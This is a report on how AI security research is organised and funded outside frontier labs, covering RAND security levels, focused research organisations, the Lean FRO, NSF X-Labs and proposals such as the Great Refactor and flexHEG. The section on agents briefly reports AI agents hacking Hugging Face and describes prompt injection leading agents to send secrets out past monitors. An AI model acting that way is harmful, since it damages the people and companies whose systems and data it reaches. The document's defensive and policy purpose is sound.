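# Organisational forms for AI security research and development outside frontier labs

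## What AI security work is and why some of it is done outside the labs

AI security means protecting AI models, and the chips, software and buildings they depend on, from theft, tampering and misuse. It also includes building tools to check that protection. Much of this work happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs own the models and are blamed for break-ins. But non-profits, engineering firms, startups, universities and government institutes also do a good deal of the technical work. They raise money on very different terms, which largely determine what they build. Anyone who wants to fund, found or join one therefore has to consider which form suits the work they have in mind.

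### The kinds of work

The best-known task is protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reports that his group at the non-profit Palisade Research stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. One defence is to let staff use the weights only through a narrow software interface, so that a researcher can query the model but cannot read out the file. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, recommends this in its report on securing weights and notes that most uses do not need full read access. Know-how about training is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

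The chips and the data centre form the layer beneath the software. One measure RAND lists for this layer is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so the limit would slow a theft. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, and the thief would have to stay hidden the whole time.

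Some AI security researchers test models for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to hack them. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's 2026 testimony to the US Congress, reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex one in spring 2026. By then, Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. A test that every strong model passes no longer measures their ability, so researchers have to keep writing harder ones.

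Monitoring AI agents is newer. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as run code, send messages and open files. Meserole describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Malicious instructions on a web page can cause an agent with all three to send a company's secrets to a stranger. A monitor is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks dangerous ones, such as an upload to an unknown address. Monitors are already needed. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) refers to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

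A proof that software is correct covers every possible input, not only those somebody tested, provided the statement of what the software should do is right. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel for which Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof in 2009.

Compute verification gives one party technical means to check how another has used its AI data centre, for example to see whether a government has kept its promise not to train a larger model.

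### RAND's five security levels

People in the field measure protection on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attack the system should withstand | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication |
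| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, not on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through copy-resistant interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Some measures still need research |

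SL5 differs from SL4 mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. At SL4 the attacker is an agency that can run more than a hundred such operations a year and moves on if one proves difficult. At SL5 the same agency wants this particular model, and it may also know methods that the defender has never heard of. *The AI Security Landscape* (Lahav and Nevo) gives the example of reading a computer's contents from the electromagnetic radiation it gives off. A researcher published the method in 1985, but governments had been using it since the Second World War.

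The levels are a rough guide. RAND offers the measures as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard, and its experts agreed much less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. Lahav and Nevo explain that the levels are useful because they let an official with no technical training tell a lab that it is at SL3 and should reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun the separate work of specifying in detail what SL5 requires.

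### Why the labs leave gaps

Labs have a strong motive to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable assets. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, expected that motive to lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps some of them to reach SL4. He did not expect it to be enough to get any company to SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of a company's budget. Spending that much would put a company behind rivals that spent less on security.

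The guess dates from February 2024, and nobody had good figures. Lahav and Nevo later wrote that the field still had to work out the cost of each level. But the argument holds even if the number is much smaller, because a lab pays the whole cost of its own security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Benton made the same complaint about safety in general on leaving Anthropic in 2026, writing that for every frontier company "the cost of falling behind is too high".

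Shared tools and designs face a different problem. A published data-centre design, a set of hacking tests or a program for checking proofs is a *public good*, meaning that many can use it without paying and without using it up, so a seller cannot recover its cost. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build and would save each of six labs $3 million. It is worth building, because the labs would save $18 million in total. But a lab that builds it alone spends $10 million to save $3 million, and its competitors each save $3 million for free. The builder could try to exclude non-payers through secrecy or licences, but people trust security methods partly because outsiders can inspect them.

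The labs pool some of their money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The amount is small for companies of their size. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years.

Other work loses its value if the lab does it. A lab may state that its model cannot break into a power company's network, or that it has trained nothing forbidden in its data centre. Such statements persuade people who already trust the lab, but regulators, rivals and foreign governments want a checker who gains nothing from a favourable answer. Even people close to the labs accept this. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba calls for independent institutions to evaluate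 models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, one of the independent testing bodies that helped make household electricity safe.

Defence against a determined state may also show no return until there is a crisis. Even the most advanced states seldom mount operations on the scale this defence is meant to stop, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of those they knew about had never become public. A lab could spend heavily for years, see no attack, and be unable to tell whether it had been safe or had missed a theft. Ladish cites RAND for the view that some of the research and development for SL5 might take five years, so a lab that waits for the first disaster before starting would be very late.

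How far these points justify outside bodies is open to dispute, because one alternative is to make the labs pay for better security themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In each, an oversight body concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough protection, and imposed common standards. The same could happen in AI, though it would put heavier burdens on industry and raise barriers for small firms. Such standards would address labs that spend too little on their own defences, but they would not by themselves produce the shared tools, and they would increase demand for independent auditors.

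A second doubt is whether the field needs much new research. Meserole argues that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices, and that access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring still provide much of the protection needed. If that is right, a large part of the job is careful implementation, which a lab's own staff are best placed to do. However, he makes an exception for agents, whose security he calls an open research problem. Familiar practices also have a poor record against the most capable state attackers. The case for outside work is therefore strongest for shared tools, independent checks, and research that has to start years before anyone will buy the result.

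### Who can pay

An outside organisation can be funded by labs, other companies, governments, philanthropists or investors. Labs buy tests and engineering directly, in addition to what they do through the Frontier Model Forum. Other companies, such as a bank that runs AI agents on its customers' accounts, will pay to protect their own systems but have little reason to pay to protect someone else's model weights. Investors fund organisations whose sales they expect to grow very large.

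Governments can pay on a scale that few donors match. In October 2026, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, according to its founder, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). LawZero works more on how AI systems behave than on protecting them from theft, so the commitment shows how much governments will spend on an outside body but is little evidence that they would fund security engineering.

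The largest new philanthropic pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. OpenAI says the Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes. Far less could go to AI security. Zaremba reports that the Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but he counts work on engineered pandemics and the effects of AI on young people as resilience, along with cyber defence and model safety.

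The source of this money also matters, because a grantee that tests OpenAI's models may depend on OpenAI shares for its funding. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

Older philanthropic money already supports much of the field's groundwork. RAND states that donors support much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and Mitch and colleagues used gifts from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), the centre's director recounts that it has since given the US government and the labs recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. All the labs received this advice without any of them having to commission it.

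### Where the people come from

Money does not help outside organisations without people who know how a frontier lab's systems work, and most of those people learned this by working in one. Bengio's article, published on 8 October 2026, is an open letter asking staff who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He writes that LawZero and similar bodies lack time and people, and he is recruiting for his own side. No lab appears to have responded to the letter publicly.

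The letter followed a month of departures. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before explaining the move, and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems.

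A few departures are better evidence of how staff feel than of how many would be available to work elsewhere. Those who left were also safety researchers, whereas an outside body that wants to harden a data centre needs hardware and network engineers, whom the letter may not persuade. Each security engineer who leaves also stops defending the lab's weights. The exchange is a good one if the engineer was doing the kind of shared or independent work that labs undersupply, and a poor one if they were guarding the lab's own systems.

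### The terms of the money

A *grant* is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose. The funder receives reports but usually no product. A *contract* is an agreement to pay for a defined piece of work, and the client normally gets the result or the right to use it. *Equity* is a share of a company's ownership. The investor pays now, hopes to earn the money back from profits or from selling the shares, and often gets votes or a board seat.

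A non-profit can take grants and contracts but cannot sell equity in itself, because the law forbids it to distribute profit. It may still charge for its services, end the year with a surplus and pay competitive salaries, but it may not hand the surplus to founders, directors or donors as owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this restriction is useful where buyers cannot judge the quality of what they are getting, since the managers have less to gain from cutting corners. Buyers of protection against a state that leaves no traces are in that position. The restriction does not determine who supplies a non-profit's income, however. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, are the companies whose models it exists to make safer.

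A legal label therefore says rather little about how an organisation will behave. Four questions say more:

1. Who pays? An organisation with one large payer lasts as long as that payer's interest does.
2. Who decides what is built? It may be the funder, the client, the board or the engineers, and they will not choose the same projects.
3. Who owns the result? A tool that belongs to a single client does the other labs no good, however well it works.
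4. When does the organisation end or change? Some bodies have a closing date from the start. Others run out of money, sell themselves to a larger company or take on a new legal form, and the people who relied on their work have to live with the outcome.

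## How a focused research organisation works

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit with a full-time team, a fixed budget and a planned end, set up to build one tool, dataset or system that a whole field lacks. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques modelled the form on technology startups and proposed it in a 2020 memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy non-profit. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that designs and launches FROs. By April 2026 it had launched ten in the United States and two in Britain, according to *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. ARIA funded the two in Britain.

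Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues first looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million (*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, 2025). Projects of this size are too large for most university laboratories but far smaller than the Human Genome Project.

### Finding a problem that nobody else will take

Universities, companies and government laboratories each leave some work undone. Universities reward papers, so a professor has little reason to spend three years making other people's software reliable, and would struggle to hire ten engineers at industry wages. Companies need something to sell, and government laboratories can build very large things but are slow to start. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes the tools and datasets that none of these institutions is suited to produce as "neither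 profitable nor publishable".

Convergent looks for such gaps by asking scientists what is holding their field back. It runs workshops, pays for white papers and holds open calls. Marblestone and colleagues guess that science has 100 to 200 gaps of the right size, and they prefer those that much other work depends on. Software that checks proofs has turned out to matter to AI developers as well as mathematicians, though mathematics had looked an odd choice because much of it needs only pen and paper.

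Much of the advice in Convergent Research's *Get involved* is about when not to start an FRO. A university lab should do the project if it could do so with more money. A startup should do it if that wouldn't badly distort the project's purpose, because there is far more venture capital than philanthropic money for science. Twenty excellent researchers with twenty separate projects don't need an FRO either, since they aren't building anything together. Convergent has also dropped three or four ideas because the results might do too much harm.

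These rules would exclude much AI security work. A tool that protects a bank's AI agents would not qualify, because the bank will pay for it. A tested, published design for a device that limits how fast data can leave a data centre is a better candidate for a focused research organisation. Developing the design takes several kinds of engineer and yields few papers, and any lab could copy it without paying.

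### Raising the budget

Convergent relies on donors to fund FROs. It helps founders develop an idea only after checking that a donor in its network might be interested, so even an important gap stays open if it interests no donor. Once there is a likely donor, the founders write a long technical proposal describing what they will build, in what stages, and who will use it, and outside experts review it. A donor who gives $10 million or more can "anchor" a new FRO, and others can contribute from $1 million, sometimes on condition that the work is going well.

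Convergent Research has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 funders for almost a dozen FROs, according to its *About us* page. That is roughly $35 million each, before subtracting Convergent's own spending.

Suppose an FRO has $35 million for 20 people over five years. That is $350,000 per person per year, which has to cover equipment, rent, computing and lawyers as well as pay. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including taxes and benefits, $10 million remains for everything else over the five years. If each costs $300,000, only $5 million remains. A software team could manage with that, but a team that has to buy AI servers and take them apart might not. Some FROs start with less. ARIA's two awards were for £7 million and £14 million, both below the original range.

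The original proposal was to fund five years up front, so that a team could sign leases and hire people away from secure jobs without returning to donors every year. In practice, Convergent tries to raise as much as it can at the start. Marblestone and colleagues write that raising more midway is especially hard for a fast-moving organisation. A team on the $35 million budget spends about $580,000 a month, so it would spend about $3.5 million while waiting six months for a donor to decide.

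Convergent now also wants funding that lets a team start small, tackle the first set of problems and find out whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. This protects donors from an expensive mistake, but it also removes some of the security that up-front money was supposed to provide.

### Recruiting the team

Marblestone and colleagues say they have been able to recruit good scientists to FROs, including former heads of university departments and people who had helped found large corporate laboratories. Sceptics had doubted that good scientists would give up academic freedom, or the chance of valuable company shares, for a job with an end date. Convergent tells applicants that if an FRO succeeds, its staff will probably be the leading experts in the field it has opened.

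Even with competitive salaries, FROs have to work hard to match large technology companies' pay for some senior posts. This would be a bigger problem in AI security than in ocean chemistry, because the people an AI security FRO most needs are often already at a frontier lab, and an FRO has no shares to offer them. It can, however, offer them work that a lab would not do or would not publish.

Many founders who come from universities have never managed a large project. Some hesitate when they need to decide quickly, or hold back results until the work seems perfect. Convergent now recommends that these founders have executive coaches and bring in operational and technical managers from industry early.

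### Setting milestones and changing them

Convergent's first proposals copied the milestones of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which writes numerical goals into its contracts. These proved too rigid because nobody could predict the right intermediate targets years ahead. Teams now keep one clear final goal, set intermediate goals that they may revise, and replan their immediate tasks several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, when they check whether the project's premise still holds and may abandon the project if it doesn't.

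For the device that limits how fast data can leave a data centre, the final goal might be a design that any lab can inspect and install. A milestone written in year one might require the device to work with a particular network card by year three, but the labs might have stopped using that card by then. The old system would force the team to build something useless or miss the milestone, while the new one lets the team change it.

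A focused research organisation (FRO) that can revise its milestones can also do so to hide its failures. A startup's revenue and user numbers show whether anyone wants its product, but an FRO may have neither for years. Someone has to judge whether a change of plan is sensible or an excuse, and donors with many other interests are not well placed to do that.

This is one reason Convergent has become a permanent parent organisation to its FROs rather than only launching them. It sits on their boards, holds them to their most important milestones, represents them to funders and helps when a chief executive has to leave. It also provides human resources staff and helps them pass technology to users. The drawback is that most FROs now depend on the judgement of one organisation, which helps choose the projects, finds the donors, oversees the work and publishes much of what outsiders know about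 the results.

### Releasing the results and closing

Convergent asks who will use the product before it launches an FRO. The results may be open datasets, software, laboratory protocols or papers. FROs mostly post papers as preprints because journals are too slow. An FRO can also license its inventions to companies or spin off a startup, but academics and non-profits can still use the inventions for research for free.

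In an interview published in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Rodriques argues that some founders wrongly believe their funding frees them to ignore publishing and fundraising. He wants FROs to publish early and often, and to talk to donors even when they need no money, because that is how they find out whether their work is any good. An AI security FRO could follow this advice for a defensive tool, which benefits from public inspection, but it would need a different rule for a new way of stealing model weights.

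Each FRO also plans from the start for what will follow it. Convergent describes the main options as ".org", a lasting foundation; ".gov", a state-supported service; and ".com", a company. By December 2025 a few FROs had become new non-profits, and Marblestone expected the first large commercial spin-offs soon. Rodriques treats the five-year limit as a guideline and considers three or seven years acceptable.

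How a focused research organisation ends matters more for security tools than for datasets. A dataset such as an ocean map remains useful if its makers disband, but security software needs repairs for as long as anyone runs it, because attackers keep looking for flaws after the grant has run out.

### The Lean FRO

The FRO whose work comes closest to AI security maintains Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The statement can be a theorem or a claim about software, for example that an access-control system never lets a user open a forbidden file.

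Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. For several years only he and Sebastian Ullrich, then a student, contributed code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Convergent approached the two in 2021, and they founded the FRO in July 2023. By then Lean had a large community of users who expected a finished product, which two researchers writing papers could not supply. The Sloan Foundation's grant record, *Convergent Research* (2023), gives the same reason for the new organisational form, stating that academic incentives did not suit the work Lean needed to become faster, easier to use and more automatic.

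The team released Lean 4 two months after it started. It has since added a new compiler and a tool that automatically completes many routine proof steps, according to the timeline in Lean FRO's *About*. Much of its current work concerns whether people can trust the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. An error in the kernel could let a false proof pass, and AI systems now produce more proofs than any human could read. The Lean FRO plans to let any user recheck a proof with several independently written kernels using one command.

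Lean's best-known users are mathematicians and AI companies. Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system on Lean, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean is also used in security. Microsoft has used it to verify cryptographic code, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses it for Cedar, a language in which customers state who may access what. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that AWS also relies on Lean to verify the policy language that limits what customers' AI agents can do.

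For Cedar, AWS engineers write a model of the software in Lean and prove that the model is secure. They then run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the answers, as the Lean FRO explains. This is much better than testing alone, but the proof covers only the model. Engineers still rely on testing to show that the program customers use matches the model, and the tests could miss a flaw. Amazon's executives therefore go too far when they describe this method as certainty that a system cannot misbehave.

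Sloan gave the Lean FRO just under $2 million in 2023, and Simons Foundation International gave it $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave it another $5 million and gave $5 million to Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of proved mathematics, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. According to slides by de Moura, Gerko's gift to the FRO pays for a three-year project on Lean's user interface. The FRO's engineers write its roadmap, but a donor who gives that much can decide which parts of it get more funding.

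In 2026 companies that use Lean began to fund the FRO as well. The startup Harmonic, whose AI model relies on Lean to check its answers, announced its gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. By the earlier arithmetic, $300,000 is not quite enough to employ one person for a year. In July Amazon made the largest single donation in the FRO's history but did not publish the amount. Its executives told Computer Weekly that they want Lean developed outside Amazon because people trust a proof more easily when they can examine the tools behind it. Amazon therefore benefits from paying for something its competitors can use for free, which makes Lean a partial exception to the usual problem with public goods.

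It also creates a dependence on Amazon. De Moura, the FRO's chief architect and the person with the most influence over Lean, is also a senior scientist at AWS, Lean's largest donor. The open code limits the danger because anyone can inspect it or develop their own version, but Amazon could still influence which features are built first.

The FRO's five-year term ends in 2028, when it plans to disband and hand Lean to a non-profit foundation like those that support the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. That foundation will need a steady income for maintenance, and maintenance attracts donors less than new projects do. Amazon's gift is a good sign, but Harmonic's suggests that many firms may pay much less than Lean is worth to them.

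Lean also shows how quickly a plan can become outdated in a field close to AI. In 2026 the team moved from yearly roadmaps to six-month ones because it could no longer commit to a plan a year ahead. Users often request a debugger, a tool for tracing faults in programs, but the team has declined to build one because AI agents are making it less necessary. A donor who had insisted on the 2023 milestones might now be paying for a debugger.

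### Public money: from Tech Labs to X-Labs

Philanthropists can support a few dozen FROs at most. Government is the likely funder for 100 to 200, and the United States has begun to try this. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended long-term agreements with FROs. In August, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs". IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* proposes X01 awards for basic science institutes, X02 awards for focused non-profits much like FROs, and X03 awards for bodies like Convergent that create and oversee such non-profits. The American Institute of Physics reported that each lab would receive $10–50 million a year for seven years.

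The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science outside medicine, announced a version of this model called Tech Labs in December 2025, with up to $1 billion in funding. It intended to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but the selection slipped to the end of the year. In May 2026 it renamed the programme X-Labs and raised the funding to $1.5 billion over ten years. On 7 December 2026 NSF said it intended to make first-stage awards to seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. One of them is Convergent's Theia Labs, which wants to map proteins inside tissue.

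At $150 million a year, NSF could fund about 21 organisations at once on the $35 million budget, or between three and 15 at the size Watney proposed. None of the programme's five topics so far is AI security. NSF lists the other four as quantum systems, AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

X-Labs also differ from FROs in ways that would matter to a security project. NSF pays teams as they reach milestones, and Convergent has found that milestones fixed years in advance work badly. This may be less of a problem if NSF's officials let teams revise them. NSF also wants results that are commercially viable and ready for private investors. Rodriques had urged it to fund work that advances a field even if the result is open source and far from any market, because private investors already fund the rest. A free design for a secure data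 centre would fit his proposal better than NSF's programme.

*Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026) answers several critics of NSF's X-Labs programme. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, has argued in *Science* for scepticism about government funding as the way to multiply independent labs. Others fear that universities will lose what X-Labs gain. Correa replies that the money comes from the NSF directorate that runs the programme and amounts to about 2 per cent of the agency's research budget. That accounting may be right, but universities still have reason to worry, because NSF launched X-Labs while its core budget faced a proposed cut of 55 per cent, according to *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (Buntz, 2026).

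Critics also ask how the public can hold such independent labs to account. NSF funds them through flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual grant rules. Correa wants light checks so that the public can see what NSF paid for and what came of it, but concedes that the details are not settled.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the case for FROs comes from people who founded them, oversee them or campaigned for them. Correa runs FAS and has championed the idea since 2020. Marblestone and colleagues are frank about their management mistakes, but their article lists nine FROs with an achievement for each and names none that failed. That is a surprising record for organisations meant to take large risks. It may mean that Convergent chooses well, that it is too early to tell, or that failures go unreported. A go/no-go point is useful evidence only if outsiders hear about the no-go decisions.

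Descriptions of one result have also become stronger over time. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute is an FRO that aims to make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells. In autumn 2025, Marblestone and colleagues reported a more than 27-fold increase in the number of samples the institute could analyse in parallel. In December, Marblestone described this as a 27-fold improvement in cost-performance, and by July 2026 Correa described it as a 27-fold reduction in cost. Running more samples at once saves machine time, but it does not necessarily reduce the cost of preparing each sample. The institute has made progress, but it is harder to say how much of its original aim it has met.

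Marblestone and colleagues define true success as a change across an entire field. Lean is the clearest candidate, since mathematicians, AI labs and cloud companies all build on it. But it is weak evidence that an FRO can create such a tool from nothing, because Lean was already ten years old when the FRO began and had a large library and devoted users. It also had other support, including $20 million that the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University in 2021 for a Lean centre. The FRO probably made Lean much better as a product, and de Moura says that running it at the present standard would be impossible without the money. It is unknown whether a university centre or Amazon could have done the same.

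A fair test would compare each FRO's results at closing with its original goals and with what similar money achieved elsewhere. Few FROs have run their full term, so comparing results with goals is only now becoming possible. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

Henry Lee, who has built an FRO, thinks the model has proved useful for some kinds of problem but is wrong for others (*Building Science Under Real Constraints*). A large coordinated team that starts before a field has the right concepts and tools can commit everyone to the wrong approach. Small groups would do better in that case because they are free to drop a bad idea. By this reasoning, an FRO suits verified software, where the method works and much of the remaining work is engineering. It is a poor fit for monitoring AI agents, where researchers still disagree about what to build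 and a team could spend $35 million perfecting the wrong design.

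## Attempts to set up mission-built non-profits for AI security

In 2025, funders and policy writers made several attempts to set up non-profits that would each work on a single AI security problem. Some wanted a focused research organisation (FRO), and the British agency ARIA designed a body that closely resembled one. None of these attempts appears to have produced a working organisation in AI security. ARIA said it stopped because it had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply much of what it wanted the new body to invent.

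### The Great Refactor

Programs written in C and C++ manage computer memory directly, and attackers can exploit small mistakes in how they do it. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a name and never checks the length. An attacker who sends 200 bytes can overwrite the adjacent memory and may be able to make the program run their own instructions. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) attributes about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors. The newer language Rust prevents most memory errors because its compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects code that might misuse memory.

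Frontier labs depend on this old code too. Anthropic writes that much of its own infrastructure relies on the open-source projects it has scanned for flaws. Someone trying to steal model weights might therefore start with a library that a few volunteers maintain.

IFP, the think tank that proposed X-Labs, wanted an FRO to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. AI would do most of the translating. The proposed budget was $100 million over five years. About 70 per cent would go on expert staff, enough for roughly 47 people at $300,000 a year each. IFP asked the US government for $50–75 million and hoped technology companies would contribute 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

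The team would first pick libraries with few maintainers and good tests that a lot of other software relies on. After the AI had translated a library, the team would check that the new version behaved like the old one, and security experts would review it. Then the team would have to persuade the library's maintainers and users to switch. IFP counted adoption as a measure of success alongside the number of translations, because a safe library only protects people if it is installed.

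The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought a non-profit was necessary because companies secure their own code, but no company is responsible for the libraries they share. It also considered a DARPA project, a new team inside government and a federally funded research centre. It preferred a focused research organisation (FRO) because an independent body could attract better people, accept private money and change direction as AI improved.

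In its proposal, IFP estimated that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumed that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The average vulnerability would therefore cost $27,000, made up of $24,000 in damage and $3,000 in repairs, and the project would have to remove about 74,000 memory errors to save $2 billion. That may be too many, since Anthropic's 2026 scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities of all kinds, though it probably missed some, and IFP's chosen libraries might contain more code. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the project would save twice what it cost, provided people used the new libraries.

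Nobody appears to have funded the project. An undated daily.dev summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum lists finding the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

Others have worked on the translation itself. DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports that the programme gave $5 million to a team from four universities. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) presents Rustine, a system that translates whole projects, including their tests, and notes that earlier researchers had never asked programmers whether they could maintain the output. Intel has released a free tool, which its *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes as deliberately simple. These projects make translation easier, but they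 are research on tools, whereas IFP's organisation would also have spent years getting particular libraries into use.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes another way to deal with memory errors, which Anthropic and the startup Theorem demonstrated in October 2026. They proved properties of the compiled programs instead of translating the libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to find any that make it crash. Google runs such tests on open-source software through OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked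 them.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian software news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

These proofs cover only the code that the tests reach, in single-threaded programs, on a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design that few servers use. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched version, so users benefit only once they install it. Someone also has to produce a new proof whenever a library changes, whereas Rust's compiler checks every new version automatically. But maintainers do not have to learn a new language, a requirement that IFP had listed as a serious obstacle to its own plan.

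IFP had advised against building elaborate translation software because it expected general AI systems to do that work before long. The project supports that expectation, since within 14 months a general model was writing proofs about more than a hundred libraries. The project also weakens the case for spending $100 million as IFP proposed, because much of that money would have paid experts to check translated code. Getting safer versions into use is still as necessary as it was in 2025.

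### Checking hardware for AI chips

IFP published a second proposal in the same series, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The proposed design seals an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that can check what the chip does. A link between the two, which IFP calls an interlock, lets the second processor inspect, encrypt and sign the data moving in and out of the AI chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and disables the chip. A secure update system lets engineers repair flaws or change the rules after the chips are in use.

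If two countries agreed not to train a model above a certain size, the second processor could record how much computation its chip had done and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model, the training data or the code. The same hardware could confirm which country a chip is in, or keep model weights encrypted everywhere outside the sealed enclosure. Cryptographers can prove some of these things with software alone, but IFP considers that those methods require far too much computation at the scale of modern AI and are easy to undermine if the underlying hardware is insecure.

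IFP proposed a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a prototype that worked in realistic conditions and open specifications that chipmakers could build to. IFP did not think the market would produce these in time, because no company has the right mix of skills, money and motive. It suggested either a DARPA-style programme, which could pay competing teams to try several designs, or an FRO, which could move faster because everyone would work in one organisation. Either would have to work openly, since a rival government would not trust a checking device whose design it could not inspect.

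The market may be less of an obstacle to some parts of the device. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* notes that AI labs increasingly want hardware security and are hiring for it. A lab would pay for an enclosure that stops thieves from reading its weights, but it has much less reason to pay for one that lets a regulator check its training runs. A non-profit seems most necessary for the part that allows those checks.

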